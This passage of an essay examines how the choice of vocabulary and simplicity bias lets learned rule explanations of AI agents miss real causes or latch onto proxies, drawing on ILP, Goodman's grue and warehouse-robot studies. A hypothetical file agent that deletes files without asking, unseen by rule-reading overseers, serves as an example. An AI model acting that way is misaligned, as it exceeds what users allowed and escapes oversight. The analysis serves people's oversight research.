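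*Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI models scientifically, recommends this general kind of test. If an explanation identifies a real mechanism, it should keep predicting behavior when researchers preserve that mechanism and break competing shortcuts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that methods that work locally can fail in deployment because the evidence addresses a different question from the one the claim implies. In the robot's case, the operator needs to know what causes the failures, but the traces only show when they happen.

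Varying situations at random is a poor substitute for choosing the tests. Burger varied US census records by adding random noise to their numbers. About 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, with values such as a negative capital gain, and preserving the correlations between the numbers did not help. A model's responses to impossible inputs may reveal little about its behavior in practice.

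Language models can also agree on predictions while differing on which parts of the input matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether open models can help explain closed ones, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. It compares two models' agreement on predictions with their agreement on how much each part of the input matters, measured by removing one part at a time. Agreement on predictions was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the agreement scores were 0.719 for predictions and 0.168 for the influence of individual words.

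### The least possible error

The robot example can be turned into a general formula. Let F be a feature map that gives every situation a description c. Let P(c) be the share of situations with that description, and let P(a|c) be the share of those in which the agent takes action a. An explanation written in the vocabulary of F has to predict the same action, g(c), for every situation with description c. Its fidelity is therefore the sum of P(c) × P(g(c)|c) over all descriptions. That sum is largest if g(c) is always the agent's most common action for that description, so no explanation can have a smaller error than

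least error = 1 − Σ P(c) × max P(a|c),

where the sum runs over the descriptions c and the maximum over the actions a. For the robot, this gives:

| Vocabulary | Calculation | Least error |
|---|---|---|
| unmarked | 1 − (0.45 × 400/450 + 0.55 × 1) | 5% |
| late | 1 − (0.10 × 50/100 + 0.90 × 1) | 5% |
| evening, unmarked | 1 − (0.057 × 45/57 + 0.393 × 388/393 + 0.55 × 1) | 1.7% |
| late, unmarked | 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.50) | 0% |

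(In the third row, the 0.55 combines marked crossings in the evening and during the rest of the day, since the robot yields at all of them.)

Adding only "late" or only "unmarked" to the language leaves the error at 5%, the same as for "always yields", but adding both words removes it completely. An overseer who tests candidate words one at a time could therefore reject both.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves a version of this limit for a finite set of examples. Any list of if-then rules must give the same label to all cases that satisfy exactly the same available conditions, so it gets at least the minority of each such group wrong. The paper's search for the best list uses this bound to rule out inferior lists early.

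That search also adds a fixed penalty for each rule, so it can omit an exception even when the vocabulary is sufficient to express it. If the penalty is equivalent to 6% of errors, the exact one-rule description of the robot has a total penalty of 0.06, while using no rules and always predicting "yields" has a total penalty of only 0.05.

### Is the vocabulary or the grammar at fault?

The lowest possible error depends only on the vocabulary. If the best explanation the grammar permits has a higher error, the difference is due to the grammar.

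Economists have used the same split to judge theories of human behavior. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate the least error with a lookup table, which simply stores the best prediction for each combination of features. They then compute what they call a theory's completeness:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − least error).

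The naive error is the error of a crude baseline, such as guessing at random. In their data, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, so a better theory using the same features could improve predictions only slightly. The best model they used for how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete, so predictions could improve a lot without any new features.

For the robot, the two sources of error look like this:

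| Vocabulary | Most conditions per failure rule | Best fidelity | Error from vocabulary | Error from grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmarked | 2 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| late, unmarked | 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| late, unmarked | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| evening, unmarked | 1 | 95% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| evening, unmarked | 2 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |

Depending on the cause of the error, an explanation with 95% fidelity may thus need a new word, a longer rule or both. With a real agent, error can also come from randomness in the policy, which even a complete description of every situation would not remove, or from a search that stops before it finds the best permitted rule.

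A completeness score cannot show that a rule relies on a proxy. With "always yields" as the baseline, the "evening" rule is 100% complete because no rule in its vocabulary does better. The only sign of trouble is the remaining 1.7%, which an overseer could easily attribute to noise.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a lookup table works well only with many observations for each combination of features. Twenty yes-or-no predicates allow more than a million descriptions, so most of the robot's 1,000 encounters could have a unique description. The table would then match the traces perfectly whether or not the vocabulary was good. Testing the table on encounters not used to build it, as Fudenberg and colleagues do, guards against this. Other ways to detect a missing word start by finding clashes, where the same description goes with two different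 actions.

### When the situations change

All these error rates depend on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a new timetable makes the robot late half the time, and half of those encounters are at unmarked crossings. The fidelity of "always yields" drops from 95% to 75%. Or suppose the robot is late as often as before, but only in the mornings, and there are still 57 evening encounters at unmarked crossings. The "evening" rule then gives 57 false alarms and misses all 50 failures, so its fidelity falls to 89.3%, below the 95% for "always yields". The robot's policy is the same in both cases, and the rule with "late" and "unmarked" stays at 100%.

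In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of failure in small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the right opening one. They then simplified part of each network by compressing its internal vectors to a few dimensions, as researchers often do to make a network easier to study. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

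Their analysis suggests that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones. If so, odd or even was a good enough proxy for depth on familiar strings. Compressing vectors and removing predicates from a rule language are different operations, but both limit which situations a description can tell apart.

When Friedman and colleagues forced part of a network to focus on a single earlier bracket, the simplified version slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested strings, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original. In networks trained on Java code, simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but no less well on Java code with deeper nesting. These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

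Newer work finds a similar weakness in feature dictionaries, which are vocabularies that a program learns from a network's internal activity. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unfamiliar text changes which directions in that activity the network mainly uses, so a dictionary built on familiar text no longer lines up with them. They divide the resulting loss into a part that no dictionary of the same dimension could avoid and a part caused by the mismatch.

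Lim and colleagues repair the dictionary by adjusting it with about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on the new text, which took less than three seconds on each of their two main models. On prompts designed to provoke false statements from the language model GPT-2 Small, a score for how strongly the output depends on the dictionary's top features rose from 0.737 to 0.963. However, they note that a feature can respond to the same inputs as before and still change its meaning or effect. People would therefore need to recheck any labels they gave to features on familiar text.

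Another approach is to discard the unstable parts of an explanation from the start. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to produce a particular behavior. The method searches for a circuit many times, each time leaving out a random part of the example images, and keeps only the components that turn up almost every time. For the class "digital watch", the discarded components mostly responded to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists. On a collection of unusual photographs, the average accuracy of the circuits rose from 60% to 94%.

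That result is less reassuring for oversight than it sounds. The full network was right about only 7% of those photographs, so a circuit that is right about 94% of them is a poor guide to what the network does on them. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" to everything would get a perfect score. Stability doesn't rule out a proxy either. If someone removed half of the robot's encounters at random, evening and lateness would still be correlated in the rest, and the "evening" rule would probably remain.

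In some cases, no record of familiar behavior can settle which explanation is right. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies to imitate the same expert taxi driver in a simulated town. Each policy started from different random weights. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the policies behaved identically when the taxi had to complete five jobs. A measure of which inputs mattered most to each policy nevertheless gave different rankings for some of them. They took five of these policies and gave them more jobs:

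| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The percentages are the probabilities of completing every job. With nine jobs, all five policies always failed. One likely reason is that the policies take the number of completed jobs as an input, and longer shifts produce numbers that never occurred in training. An explanation with 100% fidelity to one policy over five jobs has 100% fidelity to the other four as well, so overseers cannot use it to predict which policies will fail at the sixth. A richer vocabulary wouldn't help, because the policies behave identically over five jobs.

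Evidence from inside a model can sometimes fill this gap. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second also requires them to be properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the two rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group classified these strings by the first symbol alone. They could not have been relying on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong.

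Li and colleagues then looked at how the models processed familiar strings. Some models had components that tracked violations of proper nesting, and these models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But the components did not always cause the models to follow the rule. Disabling one type made models follow it less, as expected, while disabling another type made them follow it more. The components still helped predict which models would follow the rule, but Li and colleagues could establish this only by comparing hundreds of models on a task with known rules, whereas an overseer usually has one model and no such list of rules.

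## Why does the simplest explanation depend on the vocabulary?

A language can also distort behavior it is able to express. Most learners prefer short explanations, and the length of an explanation depends on which words are basic in the language. Two vocabularies can therefore express exactly the same behavior but lead a learner to different conclusions.

### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) makes the classic philosophical argument that the simplest explanation depends on the vocabulary, using an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the "grue" hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined in 2030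 or later will be blue.

No emerald has to change color for the puzzle to arise. In some retellings, such as the one in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), grue things do turn from green to blue on the date, but the puzzle is the same.

It is tempting to reply that "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was to add the word "bleen", which swaps the two colors. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that needs a date:

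| Basic words | The green hypothesis | The grue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| green, blue | All emeralds are green. | Emeralds are green if examined before 2030, and otherwise blue. |
| grue, bleen | Emeralds are grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen. | All emeralds are grue. |

A preference for short hypotheses favors green in one language and grue in the other.

Engineers could create a predicate like this by accident. For example, `normal_speed` in a car's log might mean "below 50" until a software update and "below 30" afterwards. A car that always drives at 40 would then seem to change its behavior on the day of the update, while a car that slows from 40 to 25 that day would get the shorter description, "always at normal speed".

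### Which words should be basic?

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it to make predictions about new cases. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman keeps the one whose words are better entrenched, so he chooses "green" over "grue". This matches what people do, but it doesn't explain why a long record of use should make a word reliable. It also helps least with new kinds of agents, because nobody has a record of predicting their behavior in any vocabulary.

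David Lewis looked for the answer in the world instead of in linguistic habits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that every set of actual or possible things, however mixed, has a matching property, so grue is as much a property as green. But he also held that a few properties are "perfectly natural" and mark real similarities between things.

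Lewis needed the distinction between natural and other properties partly to make sense of simplicity. Any theory, however complicated, can be stated in three words, "Everything is F", if F is defined as a predicate that applies to all and only the things in possible worlds where the theory is true. Lewis ruled this out by requiring that the basic predicates refer to perfectly natural properties.

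Other philosophers doubt that we need perfectly natural properties, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of Lewis's accounts that do without them. Even if Lewis was right, the usual candidates are properties from fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Nobody would explain a car's braking in those terms, so overseers must still choose among words that are all far from fundamental.

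### The invariance theorem

Computer scientists have a reply that doesn't require anyone to find the right language. Let K_P(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language P that outputs x. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter written in P that can run any program written in Q. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest Q program for x gives a P program for x, so K_P(x) is at most K_Q(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

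*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* illustrates the idea with a language that lacks multiplication and has only the function F(x,y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer stuck with this language would define multiplication once and then forget about F. One definition that works is

xy = (F(x,y) − F(x,0) − F(0,y)) / 2.

The definition of "grue" is clumsy, but it adds the same few symbols to a program of ten lines and to one of ten million. Someone with only "grue" and "bleen" could likewise define "green" once and reuse it. The paper therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) similarly concludes that after finitely many observations, the evidence overrides any initial preference that comes from the choice of language.

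But explanations for overseers are usually short. A rule with two conditions may take only 10 or 20 bits. Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's three independent discoverers, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) also notes that the constant may be large, though it stops mattering for long enough strings. A bound of several hundred bits therefore can't determine which of two rules that short is simpler. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, as in many formal accounts of simplicity, a difference of just 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

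The constant can also be arbitrarily large, because it depends on the two languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language that matches an existing one except that a very short program produces one chosen long string. This is Lewis's predicate F in another form. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests arguing about which encoding of programs is most natural, but says that this does not solve the problem.

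The theorem doesn't apply to many ILP tasks because it requires languages in which one can write an interpreter, and a fixed list of predicates with a cap on the number of conditions is too weak for that. Program length can differ exponentially between languages of unequal power. A program that finds the last letter of a word needs two rules if the language allows recursion, but a separate rule for every word length if it doesn't.

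### Explaining an event or writing it off

Suppose an agent that manages files has made 1,000 decisions about deleting files. In 999 cases, it asked the user first. Once, when the disk was full and nobody was logged in, it deleted files without asking. A learner can either write a rule for that deletion or record it as an exception.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the hypothesis h with the smallest total L(h) + L(E|h), where L(h) is the length of the hypothesis and L(E|h) is the length of the data E when encoded using h. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) applies this to ILP by treating L(E|h) as the length of the encoded exceptions.

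Identifying one case among 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Choosing one predicate takes 5 bits if there are 32 and 10 bits if there are 1,024. Ignoring the bits for the structure of a rule, we get:

| Vocabulary | Conditions needed | Bits for the rule | Bits for one exception | Deletions needed before the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 predicates | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,024 predicates | 2 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
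| 32 predicates, including `stranded` | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The ready-made predicate `stranded` is true when the disk is full and nobody is logged in. With this word, the learner explains the deletion. With 1,024 predicates and no such word, it writes the deletion off, and an overseer who reads only the rules would believe that the agent always asks. With 32 ordinary predicates, the two options cost almost the same, so details of the encoding decide. (The order of the conditions doesn't matter, and a code that takes advantage of this saves one bit, which is enough for the rule to win.)

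It makes sense to assign more bits to a rule from a larger vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary makes it much easier to find a pair of predicates that fits one odd case by coincidence. There are 496 possible pairs of 32 predicates but 523,776 pairs of 1,024. The lower bit count for `stranded` is harder to defend. If an engineer added the word after hearing about this deletion, 5 bits understates the rule's complexity.

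### What ILP systems count

ILP systems often use a cruder measure than bits. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes one recent cost function, which adds the number of literals in a hypothesis (its heads and conditions) to the number of examples it gets wrong. One literal counts as much as one error. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) compares a program of seven literals that fits all four examples with a program of three literals that fits three of them. On this measure, where lower is better, the shorter program scores 4 and the longer one scores 7.

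For the file agent, the rule with two conditions has three literals, so it is shorter than a list of the deletions only once there are at least four. With `stranded`, three deletions are enough. A rule's length does not depend on how many predicates are available, so this measure does not penalize large vocabularies, but it also gives less protection against rules that fit by coincidence.

ILASP, which produced the rules in the junction study, minimizes the length of the program plus a penalty for each example it fails to cover. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains that users can set a separate penalty for each example but cannot change the formula. This could be useful for oversight because, if each deletion without asking carried a penalty of 10, covering just one would justify adding a rule of up to nine literals.

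Higher penalties don't help when a short rule fits perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent made five such deletions, always with a full disk and nobody logged in, and all five happened during an audit. If no other decisions fell within the audit, two rules fit every case:

```
deletes(A) :- disk_full(A), nobody_logged_in(A).
deletes(A) :- audit(A).
```

The language can express the real cause, but that rule is one literal longer than the audit rule, so ILASP would return the audit rule even though it is a proxy. A system with the cost function in *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), which first minimizes errors and uses length only to break ties, would do the same. Adding `stranded` to the vocabulary would only make the two rules tie.

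A better search does not prevent this. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) notes that ILASP, unlike many ILP systems, guarantees a solution of the shortest possible length, so here it is certain to return the wrong answer. An overseer could ask for every rule at most one or two literals longer than the shortest, then stage encounters in which those rules make different predictions.

*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* draws on the philosopher Mario Bunge to argue that, even if the world is simple, there is no reason to expect its simplicity to match the shortest sentences in an arbitrary language.

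### The same facts in different tables

In *Schema Independent Relational Learning*, Picado, Termehchy and colleagues (2015) measured how much the choice of basic relations affects real learning algorithms. They stored the same facts under different schemas, which are ways of dividing data into tables. One schema for a university department has separate tables for students, their phase of study and their years in the program. Another combines them into one table. Either version can be converted into the other without losing information, and every rule in one has an equivalent in the other.

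FOIL, a classic relational learner, had to work out which professor advises which student. When the data was in separate tables, it learned that a professor advises a student who is in year 7 and has published with that professor, a rule that covered 5 real pairs and no false ones. With the combined table, FOIL's rule required a student in year 5 who has passed the general exams, and a faculty member who has published something and taught something. It covered 12 real pairs and 10 false ones. None of its conditions connects the student to the faculty member, so an overseer would get a very different idea of what advising involves.

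FOIL builds a rule one condition at a time and never reconsiders a choice, so a different first condition can change everything that follows. A limit on rule length can also make the set of possible rules depend on the schema. If a new schema splits each of two tables in half, a rule with two conditions may need four. Raising the new schema's limit to four allows this rule, but it also allows others that need four conditions even in the old schema. The old schema's limit must then rise to include them, which requires a higher limit in the new schema, and so on. Picado and colleagues prove that no fixed pair of limits makes the two hypothesis spaces equivalent.

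They then tested several learners on four versions of the department's data, with 102 real advising pairs and 204 false ones. Each cell below gives precision (the share of predicted pairs that are real), then recall (the share of real pairs that the rules find), averaged over five rounds of testing on held-out data.

| Learner | 9 tables | 6 tables | 5 tables | 4 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.42 | 0.85 / 0.47 |
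| Aleph (default search) | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.29 |
| ProGolem | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.48 |
| Castor | 0.93 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.54 |

No schema was best for every algorithm. The version with four tables gave FOIL its best results and Aleph its worst. Identifying directors of dramas in a film database had an exact solution, but Aleph found it under only one of three schemas. With data on chemical compounds, Aleph's default search found no rule once the table of atomic bonds was split, even after 75 hours.

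Picado and colleagues propose a remedy called Castor. It uses constraints that database designers often declare anyway, such as the rule that every student in one table also appears in another. When Castor adds a fact to a bottom clause, it also adds the facts that would share a row with it in a combined table, and when it drops one of them, it drops the others. It limits the size of a bottom clause by counting variables, because the number of variables stays the same when tables are split or combined. Picado and colleagues prove that Castor learns equivalent rules however the tables are split or combined, as long as the constraints hold exactly.

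The constraints held in the university data only after 159 records were removed. With only weaker, one-way constraints, Castor's recall on a smaller set of the chemical data ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 depending on the schema. Rules that are consistent across schemas can also be incomplete, and Castor missed nearly half of the advising pairs under every schema.

These experiments changed how learners searched as well as how long the rules were, so they don't isolate the effect of preferring short explanations. They do suggest an easy check for an overseer with an ordinary learner, which is to arrange the same facts in two ways and compare the resulting rules. For example, a vehicle's lane and distance at a road junction could go into one relation or two. If the same traces produce rules that disagree, at least one set of rules depends on how someone arranged the facts.

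## How well do learned rules describe trained agents?

Nobody can look up a trained network's true rule, as we could for the invented delivery robot, so Veronese and colleagues measure how well learned rules match what trained agents did. Besides the road junction, they study two simulations with several agents, again using ILASP to learn rules from traces, and propose four measures for judging the rules.

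### Two robots in a warehouse

The first simulation, RWARE, is a warehouse on an 11 by 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are wanted at any time. Two robots fetch the wanted shelves, carry them to a goal cell and return them to their old place or another empty one. They earn 1 point per delivery, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Each robot sees only the 7 by 7 square of cells around it. It can move forward, turn left, turn right, or use a single action to load or unload a shelf.

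The feature map has four predicates. `ego` records whether the robot is carrying nothing (n), a wanted shelf (g) or some other shelf (b). `good_shelf`, `goal` and `agent` give the direction and distance of a wanted shelf, a goal cell and the other robot. Veronese and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and learned rules at many stages. For one fully trained robot, ILASP returned ten rules, including these:

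```
forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).
right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g).
```

The semicolons mean "and". Under the first rule, the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under the second, it turns right if it is carrying a wanted shelf and a goal is at least one cell to the east.

Both rules sound sensible, but they make sense only for a robot that already faces north. A robot facing south would move away from the shelf. The simulation keeps track of which way each robot faces, but none of the four predicates does, so ILASP had no way to add the missing condition. (If "north" meant "straight ahead", the rules would be fine, but Veronese and colleagues explain the first one as a move of one cell north.)

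Even a short rule can be hard to read correctly. One loading rule requires a wanted shelf at distance 0 to both the east and the south, which presumably means the shelf is in the robot's own cell. But Veronese and colleagues describe this rule as applying to a robot one cell below the shelf.

### Activation rate

Their main measure is the activation rate. For each action, it is

activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rules predicted it) / (times the agent took the action).

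In the warehouse, the combined rate for all the rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rate for loading rose a great deal, while the rates for the three movements hardly changed.

The 30% figure is ambiguous. Veronese and colleagues write that the rate for a whole set of rules is the sum of the rates for its actions. With four actions, that sum could reach 400%, so 30% would mean an average of less than 8% per action. If the figure is instead a share of all moves, the rules fail to predict about seven moves in ten. Either way, an overseer who read only the ten tidy rules would probably expect them to cover much more.

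At the road junction, the rules described speeding up and slowing down better than "idle", the action of holding speed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one. If so, there is good reason to suspect that the vocabulary is at fault, because it has no predicate for speed and so cannot separate the two cases.

A low activation rate is bad news about a set of rules, but a high one is not necessarily good news. The formula ignores false alarms, so a rule that always applies scores 100%. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, use a stricter score called weighted relative accuracy:

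score = (share of cases where the rule applies) × (share of those it gets right − share of all cases with that action).

A rule that always applies gets 0, because it is right exactly as often as the action occurs. The delivery robot, which failed to yield in 50 of 1,000 encounters, shows the difference:

| Conditions for "fails to yield" | Activation rate | Right when it applies | Weighted relative accuracy |
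|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| unmarked | 100% | 11% | 0.028 |
| evening, unmarked | 90% | 79% | 0.042 |
| late | 100% | 50% | 0.045 |
| late, unmarked | 100% | 100% | 0.048 |

The useless first rule has the same activation rate as the exact rule. Weighted relative accuracy ranks the exact rule first, but only slightly above "late" alone.

ILASP's negative examples offer some protection against rules that apply everywhere, but only during learning. When someone computes the activation rate of finished rules on new traces, false alarms do not lower that rate.

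### Are movements hard to describe, or are words missing?

Veronese and colleagues think the rules describe loading better than movements because no other action can replace loading. Movements are more interchangeable. For example, a robot can turn right by turning left three times.

This is partly right, because a robot that has to go three cells north and three cells east can often take those steps in any order, and no rule will predict an arbitrary choice. The example of three left turns is less convincing for a trained robot, since two wasted steps out of 100 leave less time for deliveries.

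At least three other limits of the vocabulary help explain the low rates. It doesn't record which way the robot faces, which matters more than almost anything else to whether "forward" is a good move. It also has no predicate for an empty shelf location, which a robot needs to find after every delivery. Finally, the rules can refer only to the present moment. When no shelf, goal or other robot is in view, the only fact left is something like `ego(n)`, which is the same whether the robot has just entered an aisle or has already searched it. If the network stores that difference, the rules can't express it. Veronese and colleagues list time and sequence as future work.

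In their second simulation, Simple Adversary, two agents defend a target from a third. Each action moves an agent directly up, down, left or right, so no agent has to face a particular way. The activation rates for movements are much higher than in the warehouse. Veronese and colleagues reason that each movement matters more in this game, but we would also expect higher rates if the missing direction caused the lower rates in the warehouse. The comparison can't settle whether it did, because agents in Simple Adversary also see the whole field.

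A direct test would be to add a predicate `facing(Dir)` and learn new rules from the same traces. If the rate for "forward" rose sharply, the vocabulary was the problem. A technique from Coppens and colleagues could also test for interchangeable moves. They label each situation with every action that is at least 90% as probable under the policy as the most likely one. If several moves are interchangeable for the warehouse robots, situations should often have more than one label.

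### Actions that become rare

Simple Adversary has two landmarks, and the defenders, but not the adversary, know which one is the target. The feature map gives the direction and distance to each landmark and each other agent. The results are averages over five seeds.

As training went on, the activation rates for the adversary's moves up and down fell to zero. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the landmarks often being nearly level, so that the adversary mostly moves sideways. That is odd, because the simulation places the landmarks at random in a square, which should put one above the other just as often as side by side.

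The rarity of vertical moves cannot by itself lower their activation rate, because the formula divides by the number of times the agent took the action. A rate of zero means either that the rules missed every vertical move the agent made or that it made none, in which case the formula gives 0/0 and someone has to choose a value. The difference matters to an overseer because in the first case the agent still does something that the rules leave out, while in the second it has stopped doing it. Publishing the number of moves next to each rate would distinguish the two cases.

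A learned rule for an action doesn't necessarily cover the cases where the agent takes that action. Veronese and colleagues print the rules for one fully trained adversary, including one for moving up and one for moving down. The average rates for those two rules were zero, so they presumably almost never applied when the adversary moved up or down.

The opposite problem arises when a statement is true because the situation it describes never came up. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) examines this for agents trained to satisfy formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In one example, an agent must cross a frozen lake, avoid the holes and, if it ever visits a cell called `act`, later visit a cell called `reset`. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one that visits `act` and then `reset`, and one that avoids `act`. Both satisfy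 the formula, but only the first provides any evidence that the agent resets when it should.

Bacchiani detects the difference by checking whether a successful path would still satisfy the formula if `reset` were unreachable. The path that avoids `act` would, so it didn't test the requirement. The requirement's vacuity score is the share of successful paths that would still satisfy the formula if `reset` were unreachable. An overseer could apply the same idea to a learned rule such as "if a person is in the aisle, the robot stops". Before relying on the rule, they should check how many times the robot met a person in the aisle.

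### Feature coverage

Veronese and colleagues also want to know which features matter to an agent. Their measure, feature coverage, is the share of all conditions in the rules that use a given predicate. In the ten printed warehouse rules, there are 24 conditions if we leave out comparisons such as `V1 <= 1`:

| Predicate | Conditions | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|
| `ego` | 10 | 42% |
| `good_shelf` | 8 | 33% |
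| `goal` | 3 | 12.5% |
| `agent` | 3 | 12.5% |

This coverage measure counts words in the explanation, which need not be causes in the policy. The delivery robot's "evening" rule has two conditions, so `evening` gets a coverage of 50% although it is only a proxy. `late`, which is part of the real cause, gets 0%. The measure also gives a rule that applies in thousands of situations no more weight than one that applies in three.

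Veronese and colleagues also randomly swap the values in the facts, for example by changing `ego(g)` to `ego(b)`, and measure how far the activation rate falls. It fell most for `ego` and `good_shelf` and least for `agent`. They conclude that anyone who wants a smaller vocabulary could most likely drop `agent`.

For oversight, I would keep it.

The swapping test measures how much a word contributes to these rules, but the rules describe movements badly and might miss how one robot moves around another. Close encounters may also be too rare to affect an average much. Without `agent`, no future explanation could include these encounters, even if one robot regularly blocked the other. It would be safer to test the network itself by adding a second robot to a recorded situation, or removing one, and checking whether the first robot's action changes.

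### Comparing two agents

The other two measures compare sets of rules. Syntactic distance looks at the text. For a given action, it is 1 minus the number of rule bodies that two sets share, divided by the number of different bodies in both sets together. Semantic distance looks at what the rules predict in the same situation:

semantic distance = 1 − (predictions in both sets) / (predictions in either set).

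Two sets that both predict only "forward" have a distance of 0. If one predicts only "forward" and the other predicts both "forward" and "left", the distance is 1/2.

The warehouse results show why both measures are useful. During training, the two robots' rules made increasingly similar predictions, except for turning right, but the syntactic distance between the rules barely fell. Syntactic distance counts two rule bodies as completely different if one has "at most 1 cell" and the other "at most 2 cells", so it can stay high while behavior converges.

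In Simple Adversary, the two defenders' rules differed from each other in their predictions almost as much as they differed from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders probably divide the work, for example by each covering one landmark. Distances kept changing after the agents' rewards had leveled off, so they infer that the policies were still changing.

Both readings are plausible, but the rules might also differ because ILASP learned them from different traces. An easy check would be to split one agent's traces in half, learn rules from each half and measure the distance between the two sets of rules. Only a clearly larger distance between two agents' rules would be evidence that the agents differ.

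### New layouts

Veronese and colleagues tested the warehouse rules on traces from other warehouses, the largest with 80 shelves on a 20 by 10 grid. Activation rates generally fell, especially on the larger grids, but the rate for loading remained fairly high. This makes sense because the decision to load depends mainly on the robot's immediate surroundings. The researchers suggest that the loading rules are the best candidates for reuse elsewhere. I would first check how often those rules predict loading when the robot does something else, since the activation rate doesn't count these errors.

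Other work shows how strongly transfer depends on the vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrites trained agents as programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies chooses the action. In a task called DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Garrido-Merchán trained networks on an 8 by 8 grid and fitted explanations to them there, then ran those explanations on other grids. The score below is the average reward, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs:

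| Player | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules with relational words | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Decision tree with relational words | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Decision tree with coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

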